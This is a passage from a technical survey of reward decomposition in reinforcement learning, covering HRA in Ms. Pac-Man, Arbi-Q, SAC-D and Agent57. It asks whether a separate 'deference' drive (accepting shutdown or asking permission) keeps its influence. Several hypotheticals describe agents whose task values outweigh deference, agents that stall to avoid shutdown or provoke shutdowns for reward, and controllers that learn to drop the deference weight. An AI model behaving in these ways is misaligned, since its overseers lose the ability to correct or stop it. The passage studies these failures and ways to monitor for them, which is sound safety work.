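The Ms. Pac-Man agent also provides no evidence about drives merging in a shared trunk. Its value functions were small enough to store as tables, with a separate entry for every state and action, so training one could not disturb another. The values were also computed assuming random movement, so they describe how likely a random walker was to reach a pellet or a ghost rather than what the agent itself expected to do.

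### When avoiding ghosts outweighs finishing the level

An appendix to the paper describes a failure that is more relevant to deference than the scores are. An early version of the agent added up all its values. It quickly reached about 10,000 points and then began to get worse. The team looked at its games and found that it had trouble finishing levels. Once only a few pellets remained, the ghost values overwhelmed the pellet values, and further learning made the agent more "easily scared by the ghosts".

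For example, using invented numbers, suppose moving left takes the agent toward the remaining pellets but also toward a distant ghost. Each pellet gives moving left an advantage of 0.5 points. Early in training, the ghost values have barely spread through the maze, so they give moving left a disadvantage of only 1 point. Later the disadvantage reaches 5 points.

| | Pellets' advantage | Ghost's disadvantage | Net value of moving left |
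|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training, 4 pellets left | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Later in training, 40 pellets left | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| Later in training, 4 pellets left | 2 | 5 | −3 |

The trained agent starts the level well but avoids the last four pellets. The reward for a pellet and the penalty for a ghost stay the same, but the balance between pellet and ghost values shifts because the ghost values grow during training and each pellet's contribution disappears when the agent eats it.

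The random-behavior target may have made this worse. A random walker runs into ghosts that a competent player would dodge, so its values overestimate the danger. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) reports such an effect in Pac-Boy, a simplified version of the game, where agents whose heads assumed random behavior were especially cautious around ghosts.

Van Seijen and colleagues solved the problem by changing the arbiter to add up the values from the point-scoring heads and rescale the total to between 0 and 1. They reduced the ghost multiplier from −1,000 to −10 to match. In the invented example, this reduces the ghost's disadvantage from 5 to 0.05. If the rescaling sets the best direction to 1 and the worst to 0, the last four pellets can outweigh a distant ghost, but a nearby ghost can still outweigh any number of pellets.

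### Scale and the deference drive

When the drives' values are summed, a drive's influence depends on how much its values differ between actions, relative to the other drives. In the example of the colleague's files, the agent stops asking if the gap in task value grows by just over a third, even if the deference values stay the same.

Growth in the task values is more worrying. Their total can rise because the agent becomes more skilled, as described earlier, or because designers add heads for new tasks.

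The ghost problem shows the opposite failure. If deference values grow too large, the agent may keep asking for approval and leave its work unfinished. This is safer at first, but it gives operators a reason to reduce the weight of deference or switch it off.

Both failures could occur in the same agent at different times. At the start of a long job, the agent has yet to earn most of the task reward, which can outweigh deference. Near the end, little reward remains, so deference may dominate, much as the ghosts did when few pellets remained. Testing whether an agent will stop when it has almost finished would then overstate how readily it stops earlier.

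Rescaling the other drives' values could protect deference. Suppose the arbiter limits the combined advantage of all other drives to 1 point, and the deference head always gives obeying a stop request an advantage of 5. The other drives then cannot outweigh the request, however skilled the agent becomes. This protection would fail if the deference head's advantage fell below 1, for example because people stopped rewarding the agent for obeying. Rescaling can also distort ordinary decisions. If the arbiter always stretches the other drives' values to fill the full range, a trivial difference between two ways of doing a task can count as much as an important one.

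A single head can also completely dominate the sum. In a separate experiment, van Seijen and colleagues added a head that stored any sequence of moves that had completed a level without losing a life. It gave the next move in a stored sequence such a high value that the arbiter always chose that move. Because the game plays out identically from a fixed start, the agent could repeat these sequences, and it reached the maximum score of 999,990. Designers could give a deference head this kind of control on purpose, but a task head could also gain it by accident.

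Nayebi's later agent relies on fixed gaps between the drives' weights to keep deference ahead of the other drives. MacGlashan and colleagues offer a way to monitor the problem by measuring how much each reward component influences the agent's decisions.

### An arbiter with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell treated reward scale as a software engineering problem. They wanted programmers to be able to combine modules written by different people, as they do with other code. A summing arbiter prevents this because a module whose author happened to use large rewards will dominate the sum.

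Simpkins and Isbell demonstrated this with the rabbit and the wolf. The food module received 1 for eating and −0.1 for every other step, and the wolf module received −1 for meeting the wolf and 0.1 for every step without it. The modules learned their values with Sarsa, and the arbiter added those values together, a method they describe as equivalent to Q-decomposition. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by 10, the agent settled at a lower score.

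Their alternative, Arbi-Q, has an arbiter that learns which module to put in charge in each situation. The arbiter doesn't use the size of the modules' values and learns from its own reward: 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step in which the rabbit avoids the wolf without eating, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Multiplying the wolf module's rewards by 10 had no effect on this agent's performance. Simpkins and Isbell also used the arbiter's reward as the score for comparing the two methods. This favors Arbi-Q but doesn't affect the finding that the two methods responded differently to the change of scale.

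An arbiter of this kind would stop a task module from gaining influence just because its values had grown. However, it would move the conflict between drives into the arbiter's reward. The arbiter in effect has a merged critic, which estimates the value of putting each module in charge instead of the value of each action. If the arbiter's reward depends only on finished tasks, it will learn to put the deference module in charge only when that helps with tasks. A supervisor could still read the deference module's values, but they would not directly affect the arbiter's choice.

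No arbiter can avoid every such compromise. Simpkins and Isbell cite a 2006 proof by Bhat, Isbell and Mateas, based on Arrow's theorem about voting. With three or more actions, no rule for combining modules has all of these properties:

- It works for any set of modules.
- It picks an action if every module prefers that action.
- Its ranking of two actions doesn't depend on whether a third is available.
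- It makes the same choice if someone multiplies one module's values by a constant.
- No module always gets its way.

A summing arbiter lacks the fourth property. A lexicographic priority for deference lacks the last one by design. Giving it up is reasonable for a designer who wants an agent to accept shutdown whatever its other drives favor. The deference module then has to be right about when a person wants the agent to stop, since no other module can correct it.

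### Agents that wait forever

Controlling scale does not fix the error that comes from calculating each head's values as if that head alone will choose all future actions. Laroche and colleagues, from the same group that built HRA, showed that this error can make an agent stop acting altogether. Suppose an agent can either wait or collect one of two rewards of 1, which ends the episode. Each reward has its own head, and the discount is 0.9. Collecting either reward is worth 1. Waiting is worth 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8, because each head's value is calculated as if its own reward will be collected on the next step. The same comparison recurs at every step, so the agent waits forever.

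Laroche and colleagues call such a situation an attractor. They found others in Pac-Boy, such as a spot beside a wall with three fruits at equal distances. Moving toward one fruit takes the agent farther from the other two, so with any discount factor above 0.5, walking into the wall has the highest total value across the heads, and the agent keeps doing it.

An agent with task and deference heads could get stuck in the same way, neither doing its task nor asking for permission, because each head predicts that its own reward will come next. A supervisor could easily mistake the delay for caution.

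Lowering the discount removes many attractors, and sole-control heads with a discount of 0.4 achieved the best results in the basic version of Pac-Boy. But at that discount, a reward five steps away counts for only 0.4⁵, or about 1% of its value, compared with 59% at a discount of 0.9. When Laroche and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, the agent with the 0.4 discount no longer did best. A deference head with such a low discount would be a poor safeguard, because it would give almost no warning about an early step that later makes the agent hard to stop.

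Juozapaitis and colleagues found similar failures when they tested HRA's sole-control rule. In a small grid world, the agent stood directly below a treasure that would end the episode, but it walked into a wall until time ran out. The separate values showed why. The treasure head predicted that the treasure would still be there on the next step, and the gold head predicted that the agent could go and collect gold as long as the episode continued. Their sum therefore counted both rewards, even though the agent was collecting neither.

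In Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft, the HRA agent got worse with training and learned to crash. Its heads for fuel use, speed and stability all gave the highest value to leaving the engines off, which ended the episode sooner and so avoided further penalties. Two other agents with separate heads learned to land safely, so the fault lay in the assumptions about later actions behind HRA's value estimates.

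### One next action for every head

Those other agents trained all their heads on the same next action. One used a version of Sarsa. The other, which Juozapaitis and colleagues call decomposed reward Q-learning, first finds the action with the highest total and then uses it in every head's target:

a* = the action a′ that maximizes Σₖ Qₖ(s′, a′)

yₖ = rₖ + γQₖ(s′, a*)

In the room example, a* is the same for both heads, so they can't both predict that the agent will collect their reward. When the agent explores by trying random actions, Sarsa's values include the effects of those actions, whereas the shared-maximum rule estimates values for the agent as it would behave without them. A few random refusals during training therefore need not lower the reward that a deference head predicts for the finished agent.

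Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that, when the values are stored in a table and the agent keeps trying every action in every situation, the total converges to the best possible value and each head converges to the correct value for its own drive. The convergence of each head matters to anyone who wants to interpret the heads separately. In the grid world, the heads of both agents with a shared next action eventually predicted their agent's future rewards almost exactly, while HRA's heads remained far off.

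Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, used the same shared action in deep networks for Atari games. Their agent also received only the total reward and learned how to split it. The training favors reward components that each depend on few features and do not all depend on the same ones. In a toy game, the agent gained 2 for reaching a treasure and lost 2 for touching a monster. When both happened at once, the total was 0, the same as when nothing happened, but the agent still split it into about 1.9 and −1.8. On the Atari games they tested, the method started slowly but then learned faster than two strong alternatives.

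A learned split is a risky way to obtain a deference head. A reward for stopping on request may depend on many of the same features as the task reward, since the agent has to understand both the job and the request. The method could then divide the reward in some other way, leaving no head for deference. Designers who know which part of the reward is for deference can train a head on that part directly.

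Laroche and colleagues showed that updating every head using a shared next action is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning on the total, provided that every head receives the full situation as input. In Pac-Boy, each fruit head received only the agent's position, so it could not predict whether the agent would head for its fruit next or run from a ghost, and the agent scored slightly below the best sole-control version. A deference head would need similarly broad information, because whether the agent will obey a stop request halfway through a job depends on how much task reward it would give up. This weakens the case for letting each subagent ignore most of the situation, at least for deference.

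HRA's Ms. Pac-Man result is now nine years old and mainly of historical interest. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions*, reported better results than HRA on Atari games. Researchers still sum separate values, usually with a shared next action. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) describes a robot with a separate network for each reward component, all trained on the action with the highest total value. *Sequence Compression Speeds Up Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) combines Q-decomposition with a faster way of passing rewards back to earlier steps. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lets designers split a reward for purely numerical reasons, so the resulting values need not correspond to drives a person would recognize.

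Zhang and colleagues' method could also help with the earlier problem of an agent that ignores people every other day. Ordinary value heads hide this pattern because they hold averages. Zhang and colleagues' network predicts the joint distribution of the rewards, meaning how likely each combination is, so its predictions could distinguish this agent from one that defers to the same moderate degree every day. But the method still chooses actions by the average total, so it would need a different arbiter to favor the agent that defers every day.

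## Reading an agent's decisions from its value heads in Sony AI's SAC-D

When value heads learn from a shared next action, they can predict an agent's future rewards accurately, at least in a small grid world. MacGlashan and colleagues at Sony AI studied what designers could learn from such heads in agents that control simulated robots and spacecraft. Their agent, SAC-D, has one value head for each reward component, and they used the heads mainly to find out why agents were learning badly. The rewards were for things like moving forward, landing safely and saving energy, so none of the results concerns deference, but the methods for reading the heads would work for any drive.

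### From one value output to many

SAC-D is a version of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for agents whose actions are continuous quantities, such as the force on a joint. SAC uses its critic to calculate how a small change in an action would change the action's value, and adjusts the actor toward higher values. It also gives the actor a bonus for keeping some randomness in its actions, so that the actor keeps exploring.

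MacGlashan and colleagues describe a way to split the critic in many actor-critic algorithms. Designers train each value head with the algorithm's usual rule, then add the heads' values together before improving the actor. In SAC-D, the bonus for randomness also has its own head.

The team compared SAC-D with SAC in eight environments whose reward functions were already sums of several parts, using SAC settings published by earlier researchers. SAC-D-Naive, the version that followed the method literally, did significantly worse overall than SAC with its merged critic.

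Part of the problem was SAC's safeguard against overestimation. An actor that seeks high values will also find actions that the critic overrates by mistake. SAC therefore trains two critic networks and learns from the lower of their two estimates. The naive version took the lower estimate for each head separately. Suppose the two networks make these predictions:

| | Task | Deference | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
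| First network | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Second network | 4 | 2.5 | 6.5 |
| Lower value for each head | 4 | 1 | 5 |

The naive version learns from a total of 5, well below either network's prediction. This is too pessimistic because the actor is trained to maximize the total, not any single head. SAC-D instead takes all its values from the network with the lower total, here 4 and 2.5. This also helps anyone reading the heads, because under the naive rule a deference head could drift downward and suggest a problem that doesn't exist.

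The second repair, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), deals with heads whose gradients conflict in the trunk. It finds a training step close to the average of the heads' gradients that helps the head that would benefit least as much as possible. In the earlier example, the best steps were (−1, 2) for the deference head and (6, −3) for the task head. Their average is (2.5, −0.5), and its inner product with the deference step is −3.5. At the setting MacGlashan and colleagues used, CAGrad would change the step to about (1.9, 0.6) and the inner product to about −0.65. The deference head would still get slightly worse, but by much less than with the average step.

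With both repairs, SAC-D slightly outperformed SAC across the eight environments, though its scores varied more. It did clearly better at Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot has to cross pits and other obstacles. But SAC-D trained more slowly. In that environment, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, while SAC-D completed 142 without CAGrad and only 26 with it.

### Rare endings and large errors

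In Ant, a simulation of a four-legged robot, SAC-D without CAGrad did worse than every other version, including the naive one. MacGlashan and colleagues traced this to how rarely the robot fails badly enough to end an episode, even before training. After such a failure it can earn no more reward of any kind, so the correct prediction for every head drops to zero. There were few such endings in the training data, and each produced very large errors and severe gradient conflict.

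A merged critic may have smaller errors because errors in different components partly cancel. Suppose that just before an episode ends, when the correct values are 0, the head for forward movement predicts 10 and the head for energy use predicts −8. Their squared errors are 100 and 64, while a merged critic would predict 2, for a squared error of 4. When the team changed the environment so that episodes never ended early, the errors shrank and SAC-D's performance came much closer to SAC's.

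This is a concern for deference because shutdown also ends an episode. If people rarely shut an agent down during training, its heads may be least accurate about shutdown, the event that matters most. CAGrad might not fix this, because in the two environments where MacGlashan and colleagues examined it, it tended to give less weight to heads with larger errors. That kept training stable, but it could also slow the correction of a deference head that makes large errors about rare shutdowns. Designers could instead include more shutdowns in the training data.

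Training on components can do harm even without SAC-D's problem of combining two networks. *Equal-information evaluation of credit assignment in modular financial reinforcement learning* compared simulated traders whose critics learned from each component's error with traders whose critics learned only from the error in the total. Across 30 paired runs, in tests where market risk changed, component training increased the largest fall in the account's value by about 1.5 percentage points and lowered the net return by about as much. These traders used a simpler algorithm than SAC, and the main comparison included no correction for gradient conflict. Separate heads therefore need testing against a merged critic in each new setting.

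### Measuring a head's influence

MacGlashan and colleagues introduced a measure called influence for how much each head affects the agent's choice. They compute the direction in which the total value would push the action, remove one component, and compute the direction again. The influence of component i is the size of the difference:

Iᵢ(s) = λ‖∇ₐQ(s, a) − ∇ₐQ₋ᵢ(s, a)‖

Here Q₋ᵢ is the total without component i, ∇ₐ is the gradient with respect to the action, and λ is a step size. Because the total is a sum, every term except component i cancels, so the influence of component i is λ times how steeply its weighted value changes with the action. Dividing by the sum of all the influences gives each component's share.

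Suppose a robot cart can choose any speed a from 0 to 1 as it passes a worker who has asked it to slow down. It is now moving at 0.5.

| Head | Value at speed a | Value at 0.5 | Slope | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | 2 + 6a | 5 | 6 | 75% |
| Curiosity | 3 − 2a | 2 | −2 | 25% |
| Deference | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0% |

The deference head supplies 50 of the 57 points but has no influence, because its value is the same at every speed. The total rises by 4 points per unit of speed, so training will make the cart go faster, just as it would without the deference head. If the deference value were instead 50 − 10a, it would drop to 45 at the current speed, but the head would have 56% of the influence and the total would fall by 6 points per unit of speed. Training would then make the cart slow down.

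A deference head whose output is high everywhere should therefore worry a supervisor, because the supervisor may be approving whatever the agent does, which leaves the agent nothing to gain by deferring. An alarm triggered only by a fall in the head's average output would miss this. Engineers would need to check how much the head's value differs between actions in situations where deference should matter, since it is harmless for the head to have little influence when nobody has asked the agent for anything.

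Influence measures only the slope at the current action, so it can miss a change in value farther away. If the cart's deference value stayed at 50 up to a speed of 0.8 and then fell to 10, its influence at 0.5 would be zero, even though the drop would keep the cart from going faster than 0.8. Influence also ignores direction, so two heads with equal and opposite slopes get the same share. MacGlashan and colleagues' ideal measure compares the best policies with and without a component, which would detect the distant drop. They use the slope because the ideal measure would require training another agent for every component.

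### Diagnosing three agents

In Bipedal Walker Hardcore, some agents learned to stand still. Early in training, the penalty for falling had more influence than the reward for moving forward, and the forward head predicted almost no reward. A robot that moves at random falls over far more often than it makes progress, so it learns about falling first and then avoids the movements that would teach it to walk. The team started the weight of the falling penalty at 0.01 and gradually raised it to 1. Over ten runs, agents trained this way moved forward significantly more in early training.

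A strong deference drive could hold back learning in the same way if an agent finds that doing nothing is the surest way to avoid disapproval. The same remedy would be riskier for deference because the agent would learn its first habits while that drive had almost no weight, which is acceptable in a simulator but not around people.

The second problem was a missing input in Lunar Lander. At the end of successful flights, the landing head's predictions stayed flat while the actual future reward kept rising as the landing reward came closer. The simulator gives this reward many steps after touchdown, and nothing in the agent's input changes during the wait, so the agent could not tell how much longer it would last. The team added an input that counted the steps since the spacecraft stopped moving and trained new predictors with and without it. Over the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings,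 the added input reduced the typical error from 5.61 to 1.05 and raised the correlation between predicted and actual reward from 0.52 to nearly 1. A deference head could have a similar problem if, for example, the agent's input does not show how long a request for approval has been waiting.

The third problem also appeared in Lunar Lander. The reward for crashing is never positive, but after the agent learned to land, the crash head's predictions wavered around zero and were sometimes positive. The team capped the head's learning targets at zero and penalized positive predictions. This made the predictions easier to interpret but did not improve the agent's flying.

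Juozapaitis and colleagues had seen a more extreme case in their HRA agent, whose head for a velocity penalty predicted large positive values. They found that the optimizer, which adjusts the network's weights, could produce small positive values early in training, and the head then amplified them by learning from its own predictions. A merged critic would hide such errors because its total can correctly be positive or negative. If a deference drive only gives penalties, engineers can check its head for positive values in the same way.

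### What a reading can be trusted for

These cases support using value heads to find faults. An impossible value shows that the critic is wrong, and engineers can check a possible value against the reward the agent later receives. If a head's predictions match, it is a reasonable guide to how much reward this agent will receive from that drive in similar situations. The Ant result is a reason to trust the heads less about rare events. MacGlashan and colleagues warn that value estimates are an agent's beliefs rather than the truth.

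Reading the value heads is much less useful for predicting the effects of a redesign. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that reweighting the heads doesn't show what to expect from a retrained policy. Suppose engineers double the weight on deference because the agent asks for permission too rarely. The reweighted heads may correctly show that asking now has the highest total, but they can't predict whether the retrained agent will ask so often that its supervisors stop reading the requests.

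Reweighting can still change behavior immediately in an agent that chooses actions directly from its heads. In *Strategy Masking*, Keane, Keyser and Kedziora (2025) tested this on honesty, which is closer to deference than walking or landing is. Their agent played Coup, a card game in which players can lie about their cards. It had separate heads for winning, lying successfully, catching other players' lies and tricking opponents into false accusations, and it earned 10 points for a win and 1 for each of the other three. Setting the lying head's weight to zero or below after training made the agent more honest without hurting its ability to win.

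There are two reasons to be cautious about applying this result to deference. First, SAC-D's actor would keep its old behavior until training resumed. Second, Keane and colleagues proved that the weighted total converges to the correct value, but their proof does not cover a head whose weight is zero during training, so designers could not rely on it if they trained a deference head in the background and switched it on later.

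### Explaining a single choice

Juozapaitis and colleagues' reward-difference explanation shows why an agent chose one action over another by subtracting each head's value for the rejected action from its value for the chosen one. In Lunar Lander, a well-trained agent's choices near the ground depended almost entirely on rewards for low speed and for being close to the landing pad, which designers had added to guide learning. The penalty for crashing hardly affected those choices. MacGlashan and colleagues' influence measure also attributed a large share of influence to such guiding rewards.

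A long list of differences is hard to take in, so Juozapaitis and colleagues also defined a minimal sufficient explanation. It contains the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages, and the smallest set of disadvantages that makes every one of those advantages necessary. Suppose a warehouse robot waits for a worker's permission to cross an aisle instead of crossing at once. Compared with crossing, waiting has these differences in value:

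| Deference | Approval | Avoiding collisions | Task | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 | +3 | +1 | −5 | −1 |

1. The disadvantages of waiting add up to 5 + 1 = 6.
2. Deference alone contributes 4, which isn't enough. Deference and approval together contribute 7, so they are the critical advantages.
3. Without approval, the smaller of the two, only 4 points would remain. The task disadvantage of 5 is enough to outweigh that, so it is the only critical disadvantage.

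The engineer learns that the robot waits because deference and approval together outweigh the delay to its task. The explanation omits collisions, the battery and the margin of 8 − 6 = 2 points. If the task disadvantage grows to 6.5, the robot still waits, but the explanation must now list all three advantages. At 7.5, the robot crosses without permission. A longer explanation can therefore be an early sign that the margin is shrinking. This sign is absent when deference is the only advantage, because the explanation then stays the same until the robot's choice changes.

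Later researchers have added detail to these explanations. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists six works that combine decomposed rewards with other methods. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also splits each component's value by time step. This could distinguish an agent that expects approval for asking now from one that expects to go ahead and win approval later, even if both have the same deference value.

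*TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also obtained decomposed values, but without training separate heads. It used language models to rewrite a reward function's code to return each component separately. It then simulated the future of an ordinary SAC agent that controlled the water levels in four connected tanks, and recorded how much of each reward the agent would receive. This requires a good simulator, but it measures the finished policy's behavior instead of relying on a critic's predictions. Engineers could use the same method to check a deference head, but not to change a drive's weight inside the agent, because the agent's critic is still merged.

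### Whether the explanations help people

Several experiments have tested whether people understand an agent better when they see its separate values, usually as bar charts. The clearest benefit is in identifying which rewards an agent prioritizes. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), Septon, Huber and colleagues recruited people online to judge the priorities of agents that drove on a highway or played Pac-Man. After screening, 127 participants remained for driving and 159 for Pac-Man. Some saw bar charts for selected moments and others saw only short videos. For each pair of rewards, such as speed and keeping to the right-hand lane, participants said which one the agent prioritized or that it was indifferent.

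The charts significantly improved people's accuracy in both environments, but did not make them more confident or satisfied than the videos did. But because the agents' heads used HRA's sole-control rule, the charts may have shown the priorities designers had built in more accurately than the rewards the agents would later receive.

Charts work better when people can also see what the agent's choice leads to. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents videos that compare the result of the agent's chosen action with that of its second choice. In one experiment, 115 people each saw one type of explanation for three driving agents. In a second, 49 people tried all three main types of explanation.

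| Explanation | Correct judgments, first experiment | Correct judgments, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video summary | 31% | not tested |
| Comparison videos | 42% | 40% |
| Bar charts | 45% | 48% |
| Charts and comparison videos | 64% | 63% |

Even so, 26 of the 49 people in the second experiment ranked the combination last, and one called it "too confusing", so a supervisor who can choose between displays might well turn off the one that works best.

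Knowing an agent's priorities does not always help people predict its next action, and prediction is closer to what a supervisor needs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 124 people who had no training in AI. They watched an agent play a simple strategy game and, at 14 points, predicted which of four objects it would attack. After each prediction, they saw the agent's choice with bar charts, with maps of the input features that mattered most, with both or with neither. At the end, people who saw both described the agent's reasoning significantly better than people who saw neither. But no type of explanation consistently improved predictions, and at three of the 14 points the people who saw both did worst.

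The charts helped some participants notice a fault. The agent's heads predicted heavy penalties for attacking friendly forts, even when it was about to attack an enemy. It had learned these values with Sarsa, so they reflected the risk that a random action during training would hit a friendly fort. Only eight participants pointed this out. All eight had seen the charts, but most people who saw the charts did not report the fault.

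A more recent experiment suggests that people may not realize when they have misunderstood an agent. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. One explanation showed the total reward the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps, without separating it by drive. People who saw it were right 34.9% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They did best when the goal was to lose a life, the only goal with negative rewards, and were close to guessing on the other three. Videos of similar moments from the agent's training raised accuracy to 53%. Participants were generally overconfident, and how well they felt they understood an explanation did not correlate with their accuracy.

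None of these experiments included a deference drive or an agent whose priorities changed while people watched. To test whether supervisors can detect eroding deference, researchers could show them the same agent at several stages of training and ask when it will stop accepting correction. Few people noticed the fault in the strategy game, so automatic checks on the deference head's influence and prediction errors seem safer as a first line of monitoring than a person reading charts.

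## Whole networks for separate drives in Atari games and grid worlds

Monitoring a deference head works only if its values stay accurate, and when heads share a trunk, as in SAC-D, training one can make another's values less accurate. Giving each drive its own network removes this risk. Researchers have tried this with curiosity in Atari games and with the bodily needs of simulated animals. Neither line of work included a deference drive, so neither tested whether one would keep influencing behavior when other drives conflicted with it.

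### Why curiosity got its own value head

Some Atari games give reward so rarely that an agent has little to learn from. In Montezuma's Revenge, rewards can be hundreds of steps apart even for a perfect player. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) added a curiosity drive. A fixed network with random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network, trained on the screens the agent has seen, learns to predict those numbers. Its error is large on unfamiliar screens and shrinks as they become familiar, so it can serve as a reward for novelty.

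Curiosity and the game score needed different treatment when a game ended. If the curiosity value drops to zero at "game over", the agent becomes too cautious to try a risky jump toward a new room, even though it could continue exploring in the next game. Burda and colleagues therefore let curiosity rewards count across games. Doing the same for the score would let the agent collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. To treat the two drives differently, they gave the critic a separate value head for each and added the two values.

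With two heads, each reward can also have its own discount factor. The best agents used 0.999 for score and 0.99 for curiosity. At 0.999, a reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value, while at 0.99 it keeps less than 1%. Raising the score's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 greatly improved performance, but raising curiosity's as well made it worse. The size of these effects is uncertain, since the average for the best setting changed a lot when the team repeated it with more runs. In the final comparison, the agent averaged 8,152 points in Montezuma's Revenge, against 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without curiosity and 4,753 for an average human.

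When both rewards had the same discount and both ended at game over, the drives didn't need different treatment, and a single value head did slightly better than two. This is unsurprising, because the critic only supplied a baseline for training one shared policy.

Designers of a deference drive would face the same choice about whether its value should end at shutdown or continue into the next session. Suppose an agent earns 5 points for accepting a shutdown and 1 for each request its supervisor approves. If the value ends at shutdown, the agent can gain by stalling, since ten more approvals earn more than the 5 points for stopping. If the value continues, the agent can still earn those approvals in the next session, so it has less reason to stall. But it might then provoke shutdowns to collect the 5 points repeatedly, much as a game-playing agent might die on purpose.

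### Agent57's two networks

DeepMind's Never Give Up agent (NGU) learned a whole family of policies in one network, from purely score-seeking to very curious. Each policy j had its own curiosity weight βⱼ and discount. The network received j as an input and predicted a single value for the score plus βⱼ times curiosity. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, report that this could be unstable, especially when the two rewards differed in both scale and frequency, or when one was noisier. Their new agent, also from DeepMind, used two networks:

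Q(x, a, j; θ) = Q(x, a, j; θᵉ) + βⱼQ(x, a, j; θⁱ)

Here x is what the agent observes, a is an action, and θᵉ and θⁱ are the weights of the score network and the curiosity network. The agent had 32 policies, with βⱼ ranging from 0 to 0.3. The two networks had the same architecture and learned from the same stored experience, but each used its own reward. Both also learned from the same next action, which avoids the sole-control error.

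Badia and colleagues proved that when values are exact, the separate networks' combined value equals a merged critic's, as it did for Juozapaitis and colleagues' agents. So any difference in performance must come from how the networks learn.

In a joint network, a strong curiosity drive can disrupt the score-seeking policy. Badia and colleagues tested this in an empty 15-by-15 room with one coin, which earns the agent 1 point and ends the episode when taken. A score-seeking policy should go straight to the coin, while a very curious one should avoid it and visit every other square. As they raised the largest curiosity weight, NGU's score-seeking policy, whose own curiosity weight was zero, increasingly failed to collect the coin. With separate networks, the score-seeking policy was far less sensitive to the change.

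Some invented numbers illustrate the failure. At a discount of 0.99, taking an adjacent coin now is worth 1, and stepping away and coming back for it is worth 0.99² = 0.98. The score-seeking policy depends on that gap of 0.02. If the same network must also predict values of around 100 for the curious policies, an error of 0.1% of that size, or 0.1, is enough to hide the gap. With two networks, the large values are in the curiosity network, and the score-seeking policy multiplies that network's output by zero.

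This is direct evidence that one drive can damage another's values through shared network weights. The second network keeps the score values accurate, but it doesn't protect their influence on the agent's behavior. At a high curiosity weight, the best policy still avoids the coin, so even an agent with perfect estimates for both drives would avoid it.

### What the separation was worth

Badia and colleagues measured the benefit on ten hard games, using a scale on which random play scores 0% and human play 100%, with higher scores capped at 100%. Removing the separate networks from Agent57 lowered its average by more than 20%. Their scores for an agent with a joint network show where it fell short of human play:

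| Game | Average human | Joint network | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 29.6 | 26.4 | 32.6 |
| Pitfall! | 6,464 | 2,980 | 18,756 |
| Private Eye | 69,571 | 43,823 | 79,716 |
| Surround | 6.5 | −7.6 | 9.5 |

Both agents beat the human score in the other six games. The contrast is sharpest in Surround, which resembles the coin room. The player can trap an opponent, score and start again, or wander and see new positions. Results in some games varied widely between runs, especially in Pitfall!, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single game.

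Agent57 was the first deep learning agent to beat the human benchmark in all 57 Atari games. An agent with the same method of choosing among policies, but without curiosity, beat the benchmark in 54 and had a higher average score. Curiosity and the second network were therefore most useful in a few difficult games.

The way policies are chosen would be a serious problem for a deference drive. Before each episode, a controller picked one of the 32 policies based on which had recently earned the highest game scores. It could reduce the curiosity weight whenever curiosity got in the way, and Badia and colleagues suggest that this is why the controller's benefits partly overlapped with those of separate networks. If βⱼ were the weight on deference, the same controller would learn to choose low weights whenever asking permission lowered the score, and it could stop using the deference network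 even if that network remained perfectly accurate.

Agent57 is no longer state of the art. It needed 78 billion frames of play to pass the human benchmark in Skiing, the last game in which it did so. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) presents a successor that reduced the experience needed for human-level play about 200-fold. According to the paper, Agent57's split was mainly meant to keep the gradients for score and curiosity from interfering with each other, which can help when curiosity is a poor guide to the score. By 2026, Che and colleagues were using separate networks in Atari for different discounts instead of different drives.

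### One learner for each bodily need

Animals have to balance needs such as food, water and warmth, and too much of one thing does not make up for too little of another. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) built a simple version of this problem in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent lives on a grid with four resources, each concentrated around a different corner. It sees the squares around it and its internal level of each resource. Each level starts at 0.5 and has a target of 5. It rises when the agent enters a square with the matching resource and falls by 0.004 at every step. An agent that stays in one corner meets one need while the other three grow. The agent has a single life of 30,000 steps to learn.

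The agent earns reward for bringing its levels closer to their set points. In the modular agent, each need has its own network, whose reward is the reduction in the squared distance from the set point:

rᵢ = (5 − hᵢ)² before the step − (5 − hᵢ)² after the step

Raising a level from 1 to 2 earns 16 − 9 = 7, while raising it from 4 to 5 earns 1. The most neglected need therefore tends to matter most, without anyone adjusting its weight. At each step, the arbiter adds up the four networks' values for each move and usually picks the move with the highest total, but occasionally moves at random to explore.

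The comparison agent had one network and one reward for all four needs. Dulberg and colleagues gave both agents about 1.09 million weights. The single network had 1,024 units in each hidden layer, and each of the other agent's four networks had 500. Halving the width of two neighboring layers leaves a quarter of the connections between them, so four half-width networks have about as many weights as one full-width network. Both agents used the discount factor that worked best for the single network, which should have given it an advantage.

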